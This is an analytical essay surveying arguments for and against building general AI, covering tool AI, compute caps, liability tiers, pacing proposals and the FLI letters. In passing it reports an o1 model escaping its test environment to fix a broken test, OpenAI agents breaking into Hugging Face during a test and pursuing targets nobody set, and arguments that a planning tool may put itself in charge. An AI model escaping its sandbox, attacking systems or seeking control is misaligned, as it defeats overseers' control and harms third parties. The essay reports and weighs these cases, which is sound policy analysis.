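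That history also gives the field a reason not to dismiss AGI. Most of the field once wrongly judged neural networks a poor bet, and it might be making the same mistake if it dismissed AGI today. The authors would presumably reply that the field should spread its bets, which they go on to recommend.

Generality debt takes its name from technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that save work now but create more later. A developer who calls a system general can put off deciding what it should do. A hospital might buy an all-purpose chatbot without deciding whether to use it for drafting letters, sorting patients by urgency or checking doses. Each use needs its own evaluation, which is harder to arrange once staff rely on the system. The paper adds that "holistic" benchmarks are often bundles of unrelated tests, which may not match anything users need. Of the six traps, this one is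 closest to Gebru and Torres's argument about testing.

The last trap is normalized exclusion, in which a field gets used to setting its goals without involving the people its products affect or experts from other disciplines. The paper cites image software that labeled Black people as gorillas in 2015. Like the face classifiers in Gebru's study, this was a narrow system, so AGI had nothing to do with the original mistake. The paper argues that AGI makes such exclusion more serious. Its advocates promise a system for everyone, but only a few companies can afford the computation to build it, and those companies decide what it will be for. The paper gives the $100 billion profit target as an example. Advocates also talk of replacing experts in medicine or law, often without asking those experts what their work involves.

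The examples show that the six problems exist and that some are very common, but it is harder to tell how much the goal of AGI contributes to them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' position paper doesn't compare research that aims at AGI with similar research that doesn't. Chasing benchmarks and overclaiming were habits in machine learning before AGI became respectable, and they would probably continue if researchers stopped using the term. The case is strongest for the illusion of consensus and generality debt, because the vagueness of "general intelligence" directly allows people to avoid a decision.

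### Many goals in place of one

The paper recommends that researchers state their scientific, engineering and social goals in highly specific language, so that others can judge whether the goals are worth having and whether a system meets them. It also recommends that the field pursue many goals by many methods, which would mean dividing computing power more evenly instead of putting most of it into AGI. Finally, it recommends that users, data labelers, experts from other disciplines and people the results will affect help set the goals.

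Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the view that AGI is a good goal and only needs better definitions. They cite Morris and colleagues as a good example of this approach, for separating the disagreements over AGI and proposing levels similar to those engineers use for self-driving cars. They concede that such efforts might avoid the traps, and that nobody can rule out a better account of AGI in the future, but give three reasons for preferring their own position. First, people often like AGI as a goal because it offers the field a single large vision, which conflicts with having many specific ones. Second, careful definitions won't remove the term's cultural pull, so companies and people predicting catastrophe can both use it to ask for money and power. Third, researchers who chase AGI tend to lose sight of the people their technology is for. If the field must have one overall goal,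 Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

That suggestion has the same fault the authors find in AGI. Nearly everyone agrees with it because it leaves open who benefits and how; OpenAI also says it is working for the benefit of all humanity. The authors respond that established methods exist for finding out whether a product meets the needs of patients or customers, and that democratic procedures can deal with disagreements about the public interest. This is a reasonable defense of the methods, but it doesn't make the goal more specific.

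The point about the word's cultural pull seems right, but it is only an argument against using the term "AGI". A company could drop the term and keep training the same model. An objection to the model itself must rest on what general systems do or whether anyone can test them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention Gebru and Torres's argument about testing but don't develop it.

### Bender and Hanna's wider target

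In their book *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who works with Gebru at DAIR, criticize the term "artificial intelligence" as well as the idea of AGI. They regard it as a marketing term for several unrelated kinds of automation. They prefer to call the technology automation and to ask what a system automates, who benefits and who gets hurt. Like Gebru and Torres, they treat predictions of an AI paradise and of an AI apocalypse as two forms of the same hype. But they put more weight on how employers can use the hype to justify worse jobs, even when the machine does the work badly.

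Some of their case depends on the systems working poorly. They call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" and doubt that such programs are useful for much. That judgment was already contentious in 2025, and it has become harder to defend as general models have improved at programming and mathematics. Their questions about who benefits still apply if the systems work well, since employers have even more reason to cut staff when a machine does the job well.

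Those questions also apply to systems that Gebru and Torres's conclusion seems to allow. A program that scores welfare claims for possible fraud can have one task, one user and a documented error rate. Gebru and Torres could object that such a program discriminates, but it would still count as well-scoped. Bender and Hanna would also ask whether the welfare office should automate that decision at all.

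## The safety case for tools instead of AGI

Bender and Hanna object to AI partly because they think it works badly, while Aguirre worries about what happens if it works very well. He helped found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. He expects AGI to take over people's jobs and decisions, and eventually the running of society, because it would be faster and cheaper than people. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Only humans had all three when he wrote in March 2025, so a machine with all three could replace people wholesale.

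Aguirre doesn't explain in one place why the combination of generality, autonomy and high capability is so much worse than its parts, but his reasoning seems to be that each property removes a different check. People can test a narrow system on its tasks, but a general one may have abilities nobody looked for. They can ignore bad advice, but an autonomous system may act before anyone sees what it is doing. They can usually catch the mistakes of a system less capable than they are, but not those of one far more capable. Even a perfectly obedient AGI would worry Aguirre, because it would give its owners enormous power and give rival states a reason to attack them.

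He thinks people can manage systems with two of the three properties, although it would take a lot of work. A self-driving car acts on its own and may drive very well, but it can't do other tasks. A highly intelligent general model that only answers questions leaves any action to its users. A personal assistant that books flights unprompted can cause trouble, but someone can step in if its abilities are modest.

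The weak point in this argument is that pushing hard on capability, generality or autonomy usually raises the other two, as Aguirre admits in a footnote. He adds that it may be difficult to stop a very capable general model from becoming autonomous. He suggests training models to be poor at planning, or building question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do. Either would make the product less useful, since people often want a plan when they ask for advice.

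### What Aguirre would build

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, describes tool AI as an alternative to AGI. Such a system could combine general models of roughly average human ability with narrow systems that are superhuman at particular jobs, connected so that people can follow what each part is doing. A developer might use half of a fixed computation budget for general pretraining and half to make the model excellent in one field. People would keep the important decisions. Wherever the system acted by itself, it would need a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it.

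Nobody can currently give such a guarantee for a large neural network. Aguirre hopes to get one through formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program has some property, such as that a person can always shut it down. This works for short programs and simple properties, and he calls the wider plan very ambitious. Parnas's objection that a proof is no better than its specification also applies.

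He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI, and that tool AI would still displace workers and help scammers. When he asks whether people can manage even these systems, he answers "a clear…maybe".

### Limits on computation

Aguirre's plan for closing the gates starts with computation, because regulators can measure it more easily than ability. He would cap the total computation behind any model output, including training, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and a running system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The 10²⁷ cap is about fifty times what GPT-4's training took, and no developer had reached it when Aguirre wrote. Four months later, xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI, a research group which tracks AI training computation, estimated that the model had used about half the cap.

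The speed limit would affect some models much more than others. By Aguirre's figures, the original GPT-4 needed about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to produce text as fast as a person thinks, so the limit would let it run around 25,000 times faster. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, would have needed roughly the full limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second to solve ARC-AGI puzzles at a human pace.

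The accounting rules would stop a company from training a huge model, using it to generate training data for a small one, and reporting only the small one's computation. The company would have to add the huge model's computation to the total. Enforcement would depend on the specialized chips, which only a few companies make. Each chip can hold a secret cryptographic key and can be blocked from running, or from connecting to other chips, without a signed permission that someone has to keep renewing.

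Better algorithms would weaken the cap over time. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the largest models improved at that rate, performance that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ in five years, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap. He concedes this, and that a cap loose enough to allow today's models probably wouldn't prevent every dangerous AGI, so he adds rules that depend on what a system can do.

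### Liability and tiers of oversight

Under ordinary US liability law, a victim generally has to show that a company was at fault. For systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, Aguirre wants strict liability, which applies even if nobody was careless. The law already treats explosives and some wild animals this way. Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could hold any of the companies behind the system responsible and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also order dangerous work to stop. The rules would cover companies that build or host a model, but not its end users.

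A developer could return to ordinary liability through a "safe harbor" by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable, or that it uses at most a tenth of the computation the caps allow. Unless it relied on the computation test, the developer would need an agency or accredited auditor to approve its safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough.

Aguirre's licensing scheme then sorts systems into five risk tiers.

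| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that limits the risk of major harm, and independent audits |
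| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, a kill switch that nobody can remove, and proof against misuse, among other things |
| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

AlphaFold is strong in intelligence but not in generality or autonomy, so it belongs in RT-1. Aguirre estimates that training it took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, or roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is one five-millionth of the cap. DeepMind would not have needed permission to train it, and could claim a safe harbor because AlphaFold is both narrow and passive.

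A coding agent built on o3 that works for hours without supervision falls in RT-3. Aguirre gives o3 as an example of strong intelligence and GPT-4 as an example of strong generality, and working unsupervised for that long would count as strong autonomy. The agent fails because its developer can't provide the required guarantee. Making it ask permission before every step probably wouldn't help, because a system counts as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it carry out long tasks alone, and the permission request is easy to delete.

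The scheme therefore applies to existing products, though its stated aim is to prevent a system that doesn't exist yet. Aguirre lists "advanced coding assistants" as examples of tool AI, but under his definitions the better coding agents of 2026 would be hard to exclude from RT-3.

### Earlier and later versions of the idea

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, did not plan to recommend donating to the institute, which was working on how to give a superintelligent agent safe goals. He complained that it had neglected a safer design, an AI that works as a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. A tool and an agent may both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool only reports that action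 and its likely results, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky argued that if programmers can separate calculating the best action from carrying it out, they can leave out the second step.

Some people had told him that a tool would have to act to collect data. He answered that it could work with the data it had and recommend what people should collect next.

Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, called the proposal a "planning Oracle" in his response, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Planning is a real difficulty for the proposal, since a bad plan can do harm even if a person carries it out. A summary of the plan might omit a side effect its readers would have cared about. The plan might also be to let the tool act. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post, describes someone asking an AI for the most efficient way to reach a goal with the resources available. One of those resources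 is the AI itself, so the best plan may put it in charge.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) extended the idea to a collection of services, each with a bounded task. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually cover anything people expect of AGI. His example is a superhuman translator, which might need to know a great deal of history and chemistry but would still only turn one text into another and then stop. Developers could also improve a service centrally and test each new version before release, as a carmaker can with data from a fleet of self-driving cars.

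Drexler concluded that self-modifying AGI agents would offer "no compelling value" beyond what the services provided. He still thought the services could be dangerous, because they could help criminals or interact in ways that amounted to an agent nobody had designed. He saw no clear line between a safe service and an unsafe agent, and he expected someone to build AGI unless others actively prevented it. Companies now sell AI as a service, but many of those services run on the same few general models, so the parts are much less separate than he had envisaged.

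Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to remove agency from the model itself. In February 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with one part that would generate theories to explain data and another that would use those theories to answer questions and give probabilities for the answers. A language model learns to imitate what people write, including people who are lying or trying to get something. The Scientist AI would instead treat the fact that somebody wrote a sentence as data and look for the best explanation of it.

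Bengio does not assume that everyone will give up agents. He also wants the Scientist AI to check them, by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm so that other software can block the action if the probability is too high. In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit called LawZero, with about $30 million, to develop the idea. He told the *Guardian* that he first had to demonstrate the method and could then ask donors, governments or AI companies to fund a version at the scale of the leading models, because the Scientist AI must be at least as smart as the agent it checks. At the start of 2026 LawZero was still working on the demonstration, so there was no Scientist AI to compare with the best agents.

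### Why tools turn into agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people won't be content with tools. Drivers, for example, would rather be driven to their destination than get good directions. Human review also slows a process down. If review takes a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up every other step can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. If a person accounts for half the delay in a stock-trading program's decisions, the program can never run more than twice as fast. As the AI gets better, its owner gains more by removing the person.

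The human reviewer may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", people and programs play as teams. The humans contributed a lot at first, but from around 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools. AlphaGo first studied records of human games, which brought it to a professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could then explore positions that never appeared in the records. Similarly, a program that only studied random movements of a robot arm would probably never see the arm grip anything, whereas one that controlled the arm could build on each partial success.

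The argument about learning is less damaging to tool AI than it first appears. AlphaGo learned by trial and error during training, but the finished program still only played Go. A company can likewise train a model this way and then sell it as a product that only answers questions. Gwern also counts many internal steps as "actions", such as a network selecting which part of a sentence to process, and these don't affect the outside world.

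It is harder to know whether the training leaves a model inclined to act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The model used a route its testers had not meant to leave open, but OpenAI had given it the means to run commands, so the case doesn't show that a model limited to printing text would escape.

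The argument about money has held up very well. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, an outside developer published Auto-GPT, which ran the model in a loop to pursue goals. It worked poorly, but AI companies were soon building their own agents. In early 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser for its customers, and Deep Research, which searched the web and wrote reports. Anthropic made its coding agent, Claude Code, generally available that May. Anthropic said the product was earning $1 billion a year within six months, and more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026. Customers could already get programming help from Anthropic's chatbot, but they paid a great deal more for a version that did the programming for them.

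Aguirre's arithmetic on reliability helps explain why agents improved so suddenly. An agent that must get 20 steps right in a row needs to be about 97 percent reliable at each step to succeed half the time. At 99.7 percent, it can manage about 200 steps with the same odds. This is only a rough guide, because real agents can notice and correct some of their errors, but a small gain in accuracy can make an agent useful for much longer tasks. Programming is also unusually forgiving of errors, because tests catch many mistakes and a programmer can undo a bad change, so customers who trust an agent with code might not trust it with their bank accounts.

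### Whether law can change the incentive

Supporters of tool AI can't expect the market to choose it, but a law could change what the market rewards. Gwern accepts that regulation "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, though he says the pressure to use them will remain.

Suppose an agent would earn its developer $100 million a year more than a tool made from the same model, but has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $20 billion in damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year. If victims could recover only a tenth of it, because fault is hard to prove, the developer would expect to pay $20 million a year and would build the agent. If strict liability made the developer pay for all the damage, it would do better to sell the tool. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how Aguirre's rule could work without banning anything.

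Liability works worst for the largest disasters. A company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody could sue after the kind of catastrophe Aguirre fears most. He says liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks to the public, which is why he also wants licenses and caps. The law would also have to cover people outside these companies, since anyone who can download a model can build another agent like Auto-GPT around it. Karnofsky gave a similar answer in 2012 to people who thought a race for power would lead someone to launch an agent. He argued that such a person would also ignore theories about safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to prevent the launch. Companies in countries without such rules would still have the original incentive.

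### Narrow systems that are dangerous

A narrow tool that never acts by itself can still be dangerous if its task is dangerous. Biologists use AI to design new proteins, such as medicines, and the same programs can redesign toxins. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used such programs to rewrite 72 harmful proteins in tens of thousands of ways. Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests for dangerous sequences, but their software missed many of the rewritten versions. After the team helped improve the software, it caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to still work. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have been toxic.

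Limits on computation wouldn't cover these programs. Evo 2, a large model of DNA from the Arc Institute, took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, below even Aguirre's threshold for reporting. Its developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data. But they published the model's weights, so someone with the right data and skills could train it on those viruses.

Aguirre addresses the problem in another footnote, where he writes that an expert virology system should probably go into a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. That would fix his licensing scheme, but his liability rules have no matching exception. The developer of such a system could ask for a safe harbor because the system is narrow and passive, and would face strict liability only if the auditor refused.

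The danger of a biological design program also depends on who can use it. At present, misusing one requires training in biology and a laboratory to make what it designs. A capable general model could supply some of that expertise, and an agent could run the program for its user. Preventing AGI would therefore make narrow biological tools somewhat less dangerous, but a trained biologist could still misuse them without a general model.

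## The case for continuing to build general AI

Some of the people most determined to build general AI share Aguirre's fear of it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks a careless developer could lose control of a powerful system, and in September 2026 he asked the whole industry to slow down. He still opposes abandoning general AI. Others who oppose abandoning it disagree with him about the danger and think talk of superintelligence is confused.

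### Cures and the cost of delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If he is right about what AI can do, every year of delay will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented.

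OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, make a similar claim about the present in OpenAI's November 30, 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping to find treatments for diseases, and that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They don't name any specific discoveries or treatments.

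Mathematics provides the firmest checks on such claims. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto used OpenAI's general model GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's program Aristotle to solve problem 728 on a list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is to determine when one product of factorials divides another. Aristotle writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so there is little doubt that the proof is valid. But Erdős had worded the question badly, and mathematicians first had to agree on what he meant. They also found earlier results with similar proofs.

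The Erdős proof was a modest result, and it isn't evidence about medicine. Showing that general AI saves lives would require evidence that patients got a treatment sooner because of it, and an estimate of how long researchers would have taken without it. It isn't even clear that the proof counts in favor of general systems, since one of the two systems involved was specialized.

An article in the online magazine Persuasion extends the argument to defense against disasters. It responds to Andrea Miotti, who wants a treaty banning superintelligence. The article acknowledges that AI could help someone design a deadly virus, but argues that the same systems might quickly produce a vaccine, perhaps even a universal one, and that a ban could block both uses.

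Supporters of abandoning AGI can answer that vaccine design is a defined task, and that biologists already have narrow tools for such tasks, including AlphaFold. Faster design may also help an attacker more than a defender, because a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine needs trials and manufacturing before clinics can give it to millions of people.

Amodei has conceded that biology has physical limits. Intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", he wrote in a 2024 essay that TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* revisits. If a new drug takes ten years to develop and human trials take six of them, a system that did everything else instantly would save four years. Amodei could fairly reply that better candidates would fail less often and that researchers could develop many more drugs at once. In the essay, he still expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress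 into 5 to 10.

Even if one accepts his hopes, the lives lost to delay have to be weighed against the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If general AI would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4 percent of everyone alive. The delay would therefore be worth it if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone as worried as Aguirre would easily accept that trade. Permanent abandonment is harder to justify this way, because the additional deaths accumulate each year until narrow tools catch up. After twenty years they would total 600 million, and abandonment would have to reduce the risk by about 7 percentage points.

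In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that careful developers can make the risks very small. He rejects the view that the risk is a fixed number, comparing it to rolling "grim cosmic dice". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Care reduces some risks, but nobody has shown that it would be enough for a system far more capable than its developers.

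### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, don't think anyone needs to settle that question to make good policy. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools under human control. They call the usual conception of superintelligence "incoherent" and reject the promise of a machine that transforms the economy within a few years.

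"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and adopting those products. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital has to change how its staff work and find out whether the product is safe before using it. They expect the large economic effects to take decades. Factories also took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it.

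One of their examples is a program that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and gave many false alarms. The example supports their view that harm depends heavily on how people deploy a system. It is also awkward for advocates of well-scoped AI, because the program failed despite having one task and a known group of users.

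Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse by changing the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would put more of the defense in email filters and other protections closer to the victims. They call the general approach resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage and recover from it. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few approved developers, which they think would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power. If everyone then depended on the same few models, one flaw could affect everyone. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would "make things much worse" if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

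Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points of agreement with members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects far faster progress. Both sides accepted that "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do all human cognitive work, would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that AI alignment, the problem of getting systems to act as people intend, is unsolved. This clarified the original essay more than it reversed it, since Narayanan and Kapoor still doubted that such a system was near. But it makes their case against a ban depend on a forecast, so someone who expects strong AGI soon can accept much of their analysis and still want to prevent it.

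The safety critics' strongest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor is that serious harm can now occur before anyone deploys a product. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories doesn't protect anyone from that, and it doesn't slow a company that uses a new model in its own laboratory to develop the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI failed at ordinary computer security, which is the sort of control they recommend. That is a fair reply for this incident, but it will hold for later ones only if ordinary security keeps working as the agents improve.

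Ethics critics can argue that if AI is a "normal" technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, its makers should have to say what it is for and show that it works, as regulators expect of the makers of drugs and elevators. The comparison with electricity gives Narayanan and Kapoor some defense, since regulators test toasters and heaters without asking what electricity is for, and would likewise test the products that companies build from a model. This defense is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which is itself a product but, like electricity, has no specific purpose to test it against.

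### Pacing

Instead of abandoning AGI, Amodei proposes pacing, or deliberately slowing frontier development. He came to this view in September because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, known as recursive self-improvement, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown that agents could pursue targets nobody gave them. He wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He made clear that pacing does not mean halting training, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The aim was to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability, he said, as quoted in the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*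 (2026).

The November essay turns this into an outline for a law. Developers would have to assess the risks of models they train or use internally as well as those they release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, with access much like an employee's. The other two parts would limit development directly. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The authorities could block training or deployment when a model passes certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei would keep ordinary fault-based liability, while Aguirre wants strict liability for the most dangerous systems.

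| Proposal | What it would limit | By how much | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | The rate at which companies improve their models | Enough to gain perhaps a year or two | Companies and governments, by agreement |
| Amodei, November | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and longer if an agency decides | An agency, under a new law |
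| Anthropic's own commitment | The same use of its own models | 14 days after training | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, November | How far superintelligence exceeds people | No figure, and the limits could rise | Left open |

During the waiting period, a company could still sell the new model, use it for safety research, and keep working on its successor with older models. Anthropic adopted the 14-day version as an experiment and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

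OpenAI's proposal would limit capability rather than speed. Altman and Brockman want "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a system with the right aims might be impossible to control if nobody could understand it. They would also require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can reliably monitor what the model is doing.

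They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

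OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity also seems a poor measure of how far models are from people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next token better than humans, so models passed people on this measure years before anyone called them superintelligent.

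None of these proposals gives up the goal. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states might get there first, the benefits are great and companies can build AI safely. Altman and Brockman want common standards so that progress can continue without penalizing the more cautious companies. Yet all three would abandon the goal under some conditions. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, and Altman and Brockman "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They differ from the safety critics mainly over the burden of proof, since the critics want proof of safety before anyone goes further.

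In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) argues that Anthropic's delays are far too short. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car instead of slowing down a little. He calculates that if the point of no return is six model generations away, Anthropic's 14-day waits would delay it by 84 days. On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months, which is at the low end of what Amodei wanted in September. These estimates are generous because other work would continue during each wait.

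Longer waits would not answer the objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project that nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a future model will pose, so approval of individual models could become "safety-washing". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports their argument and a complaint from Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI. Bullock agrees with much of Amodei's essay but says that the one federal bill Anthropic has supported would have done none of what the essay proposes. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected in September to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei's call for binding law partly answers Karpf, but OpenAI's statement does not. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, says the statement amounts to "no limits".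 That is a little unfair, since the statement does demand safeguards at each threshold, but without a number or an enforcer nobody could tell whether a company had broken the rule.

Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Amodei's answer would show how much his position depends on China. If he would accept the pause, he and the supporters of a treaty disagree mostly about whether a treaty is possible. If he would refuse, his case depends on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that companies can build it safely.

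Gebru and Torres's objection would apply even under very strict pacing. A company could wait 90 days, admit evaluators and stay below every threshold, and still release a model without saying what it is for.

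## Where the ethics and safety critics agree and disagree

Aguirre and Gebru both want companies to stop pursuing AGI, but the organizations they helped found have been at odds since at least March 2023. That month, in the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute called on every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Companies would use the time to agree on safety rules with outside experts, and governments would impose a moratorium if the companies refused to pause. Signers included Bengio and Musk.

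### The 2023 letter and the reply

The letter's footnotes list research on the risks of AI alphabetically, so "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" comes first, just above Bostrom's book on superintelligence. In that 2021 paper, Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell argued that very large language models use a great deal of energy and absorb the prejudices in their training text. They also argued that such a model strings words together by probability, like a parrot, while readers imagine a mind behind them.

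The four authors did not welcome the citation. In a reply that DAIR (2023) published on March 31, they dismissed the letter's "powerful digital minds" as imaginary and blamed longtermism for the interest in them. They said products already in use were causing harm, as companies exploited workers and took people's data, synthetic media spread, and a few people gained power over everyone else. A pause would not have addressed these harms, since the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it would not affect systems already on the market. Torres, quoted in Paul's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, complained that the letter ignored social justice, and cited reports that Kenyan contractors had earned poverty-level wages reviewing graphic content for ChatGPT.

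The institute's funding and motives added to the distrust. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation gave the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's view of AI benefited the institute's supporters. She also objected that the meaning of "more powerful than GPT4" was unclear, which was fair because the letter gave no way to measure it.

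Another complaint was less fair. The institute had listed eugenics, along with human cloning, among the "potentially catastrophic" things society had managed to stop. The authors objected that eugenics was a real harm and still going on, but the institute was citing it as something people were right to stop.

The two groups still wanted some of the same rules. Both asked for ways to identify synthetic media and wanted developers to answer for the harm their systems cause. They agreed that "unelected tech leaders" should not make the big decisions. The four authors also wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and wanted a say for the people most affected, such as artists, gig workers and migrants facing automated border controls. They did not endorse the pause, which never happened. The Decoder later judged that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

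### The Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the institute published another statement, this one a single sentence long. Its signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and when the idea has "strong public buy-in".

Even if scientists all agreed that superintelligence was safe, this prohibition would remain if most people still didn't want it. That brings the institute closer to the 2023 reply, which argued that people outside the laboratories should have a say. But the statement doesn't specify how to measure consensus or buy-in, or whose buy-in counts. A national majority could approve a system whose harms fall mostly on migrants and gig workers.

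The statement had an unusual mixture of signatories. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, reported it on the day of its release. Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, signed it, as did Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names many others, including the AI researchers Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and several evangelical leaders. By August 2026 the statement had about 134,000 signatures, roughly four times as many as the 2023 letter.

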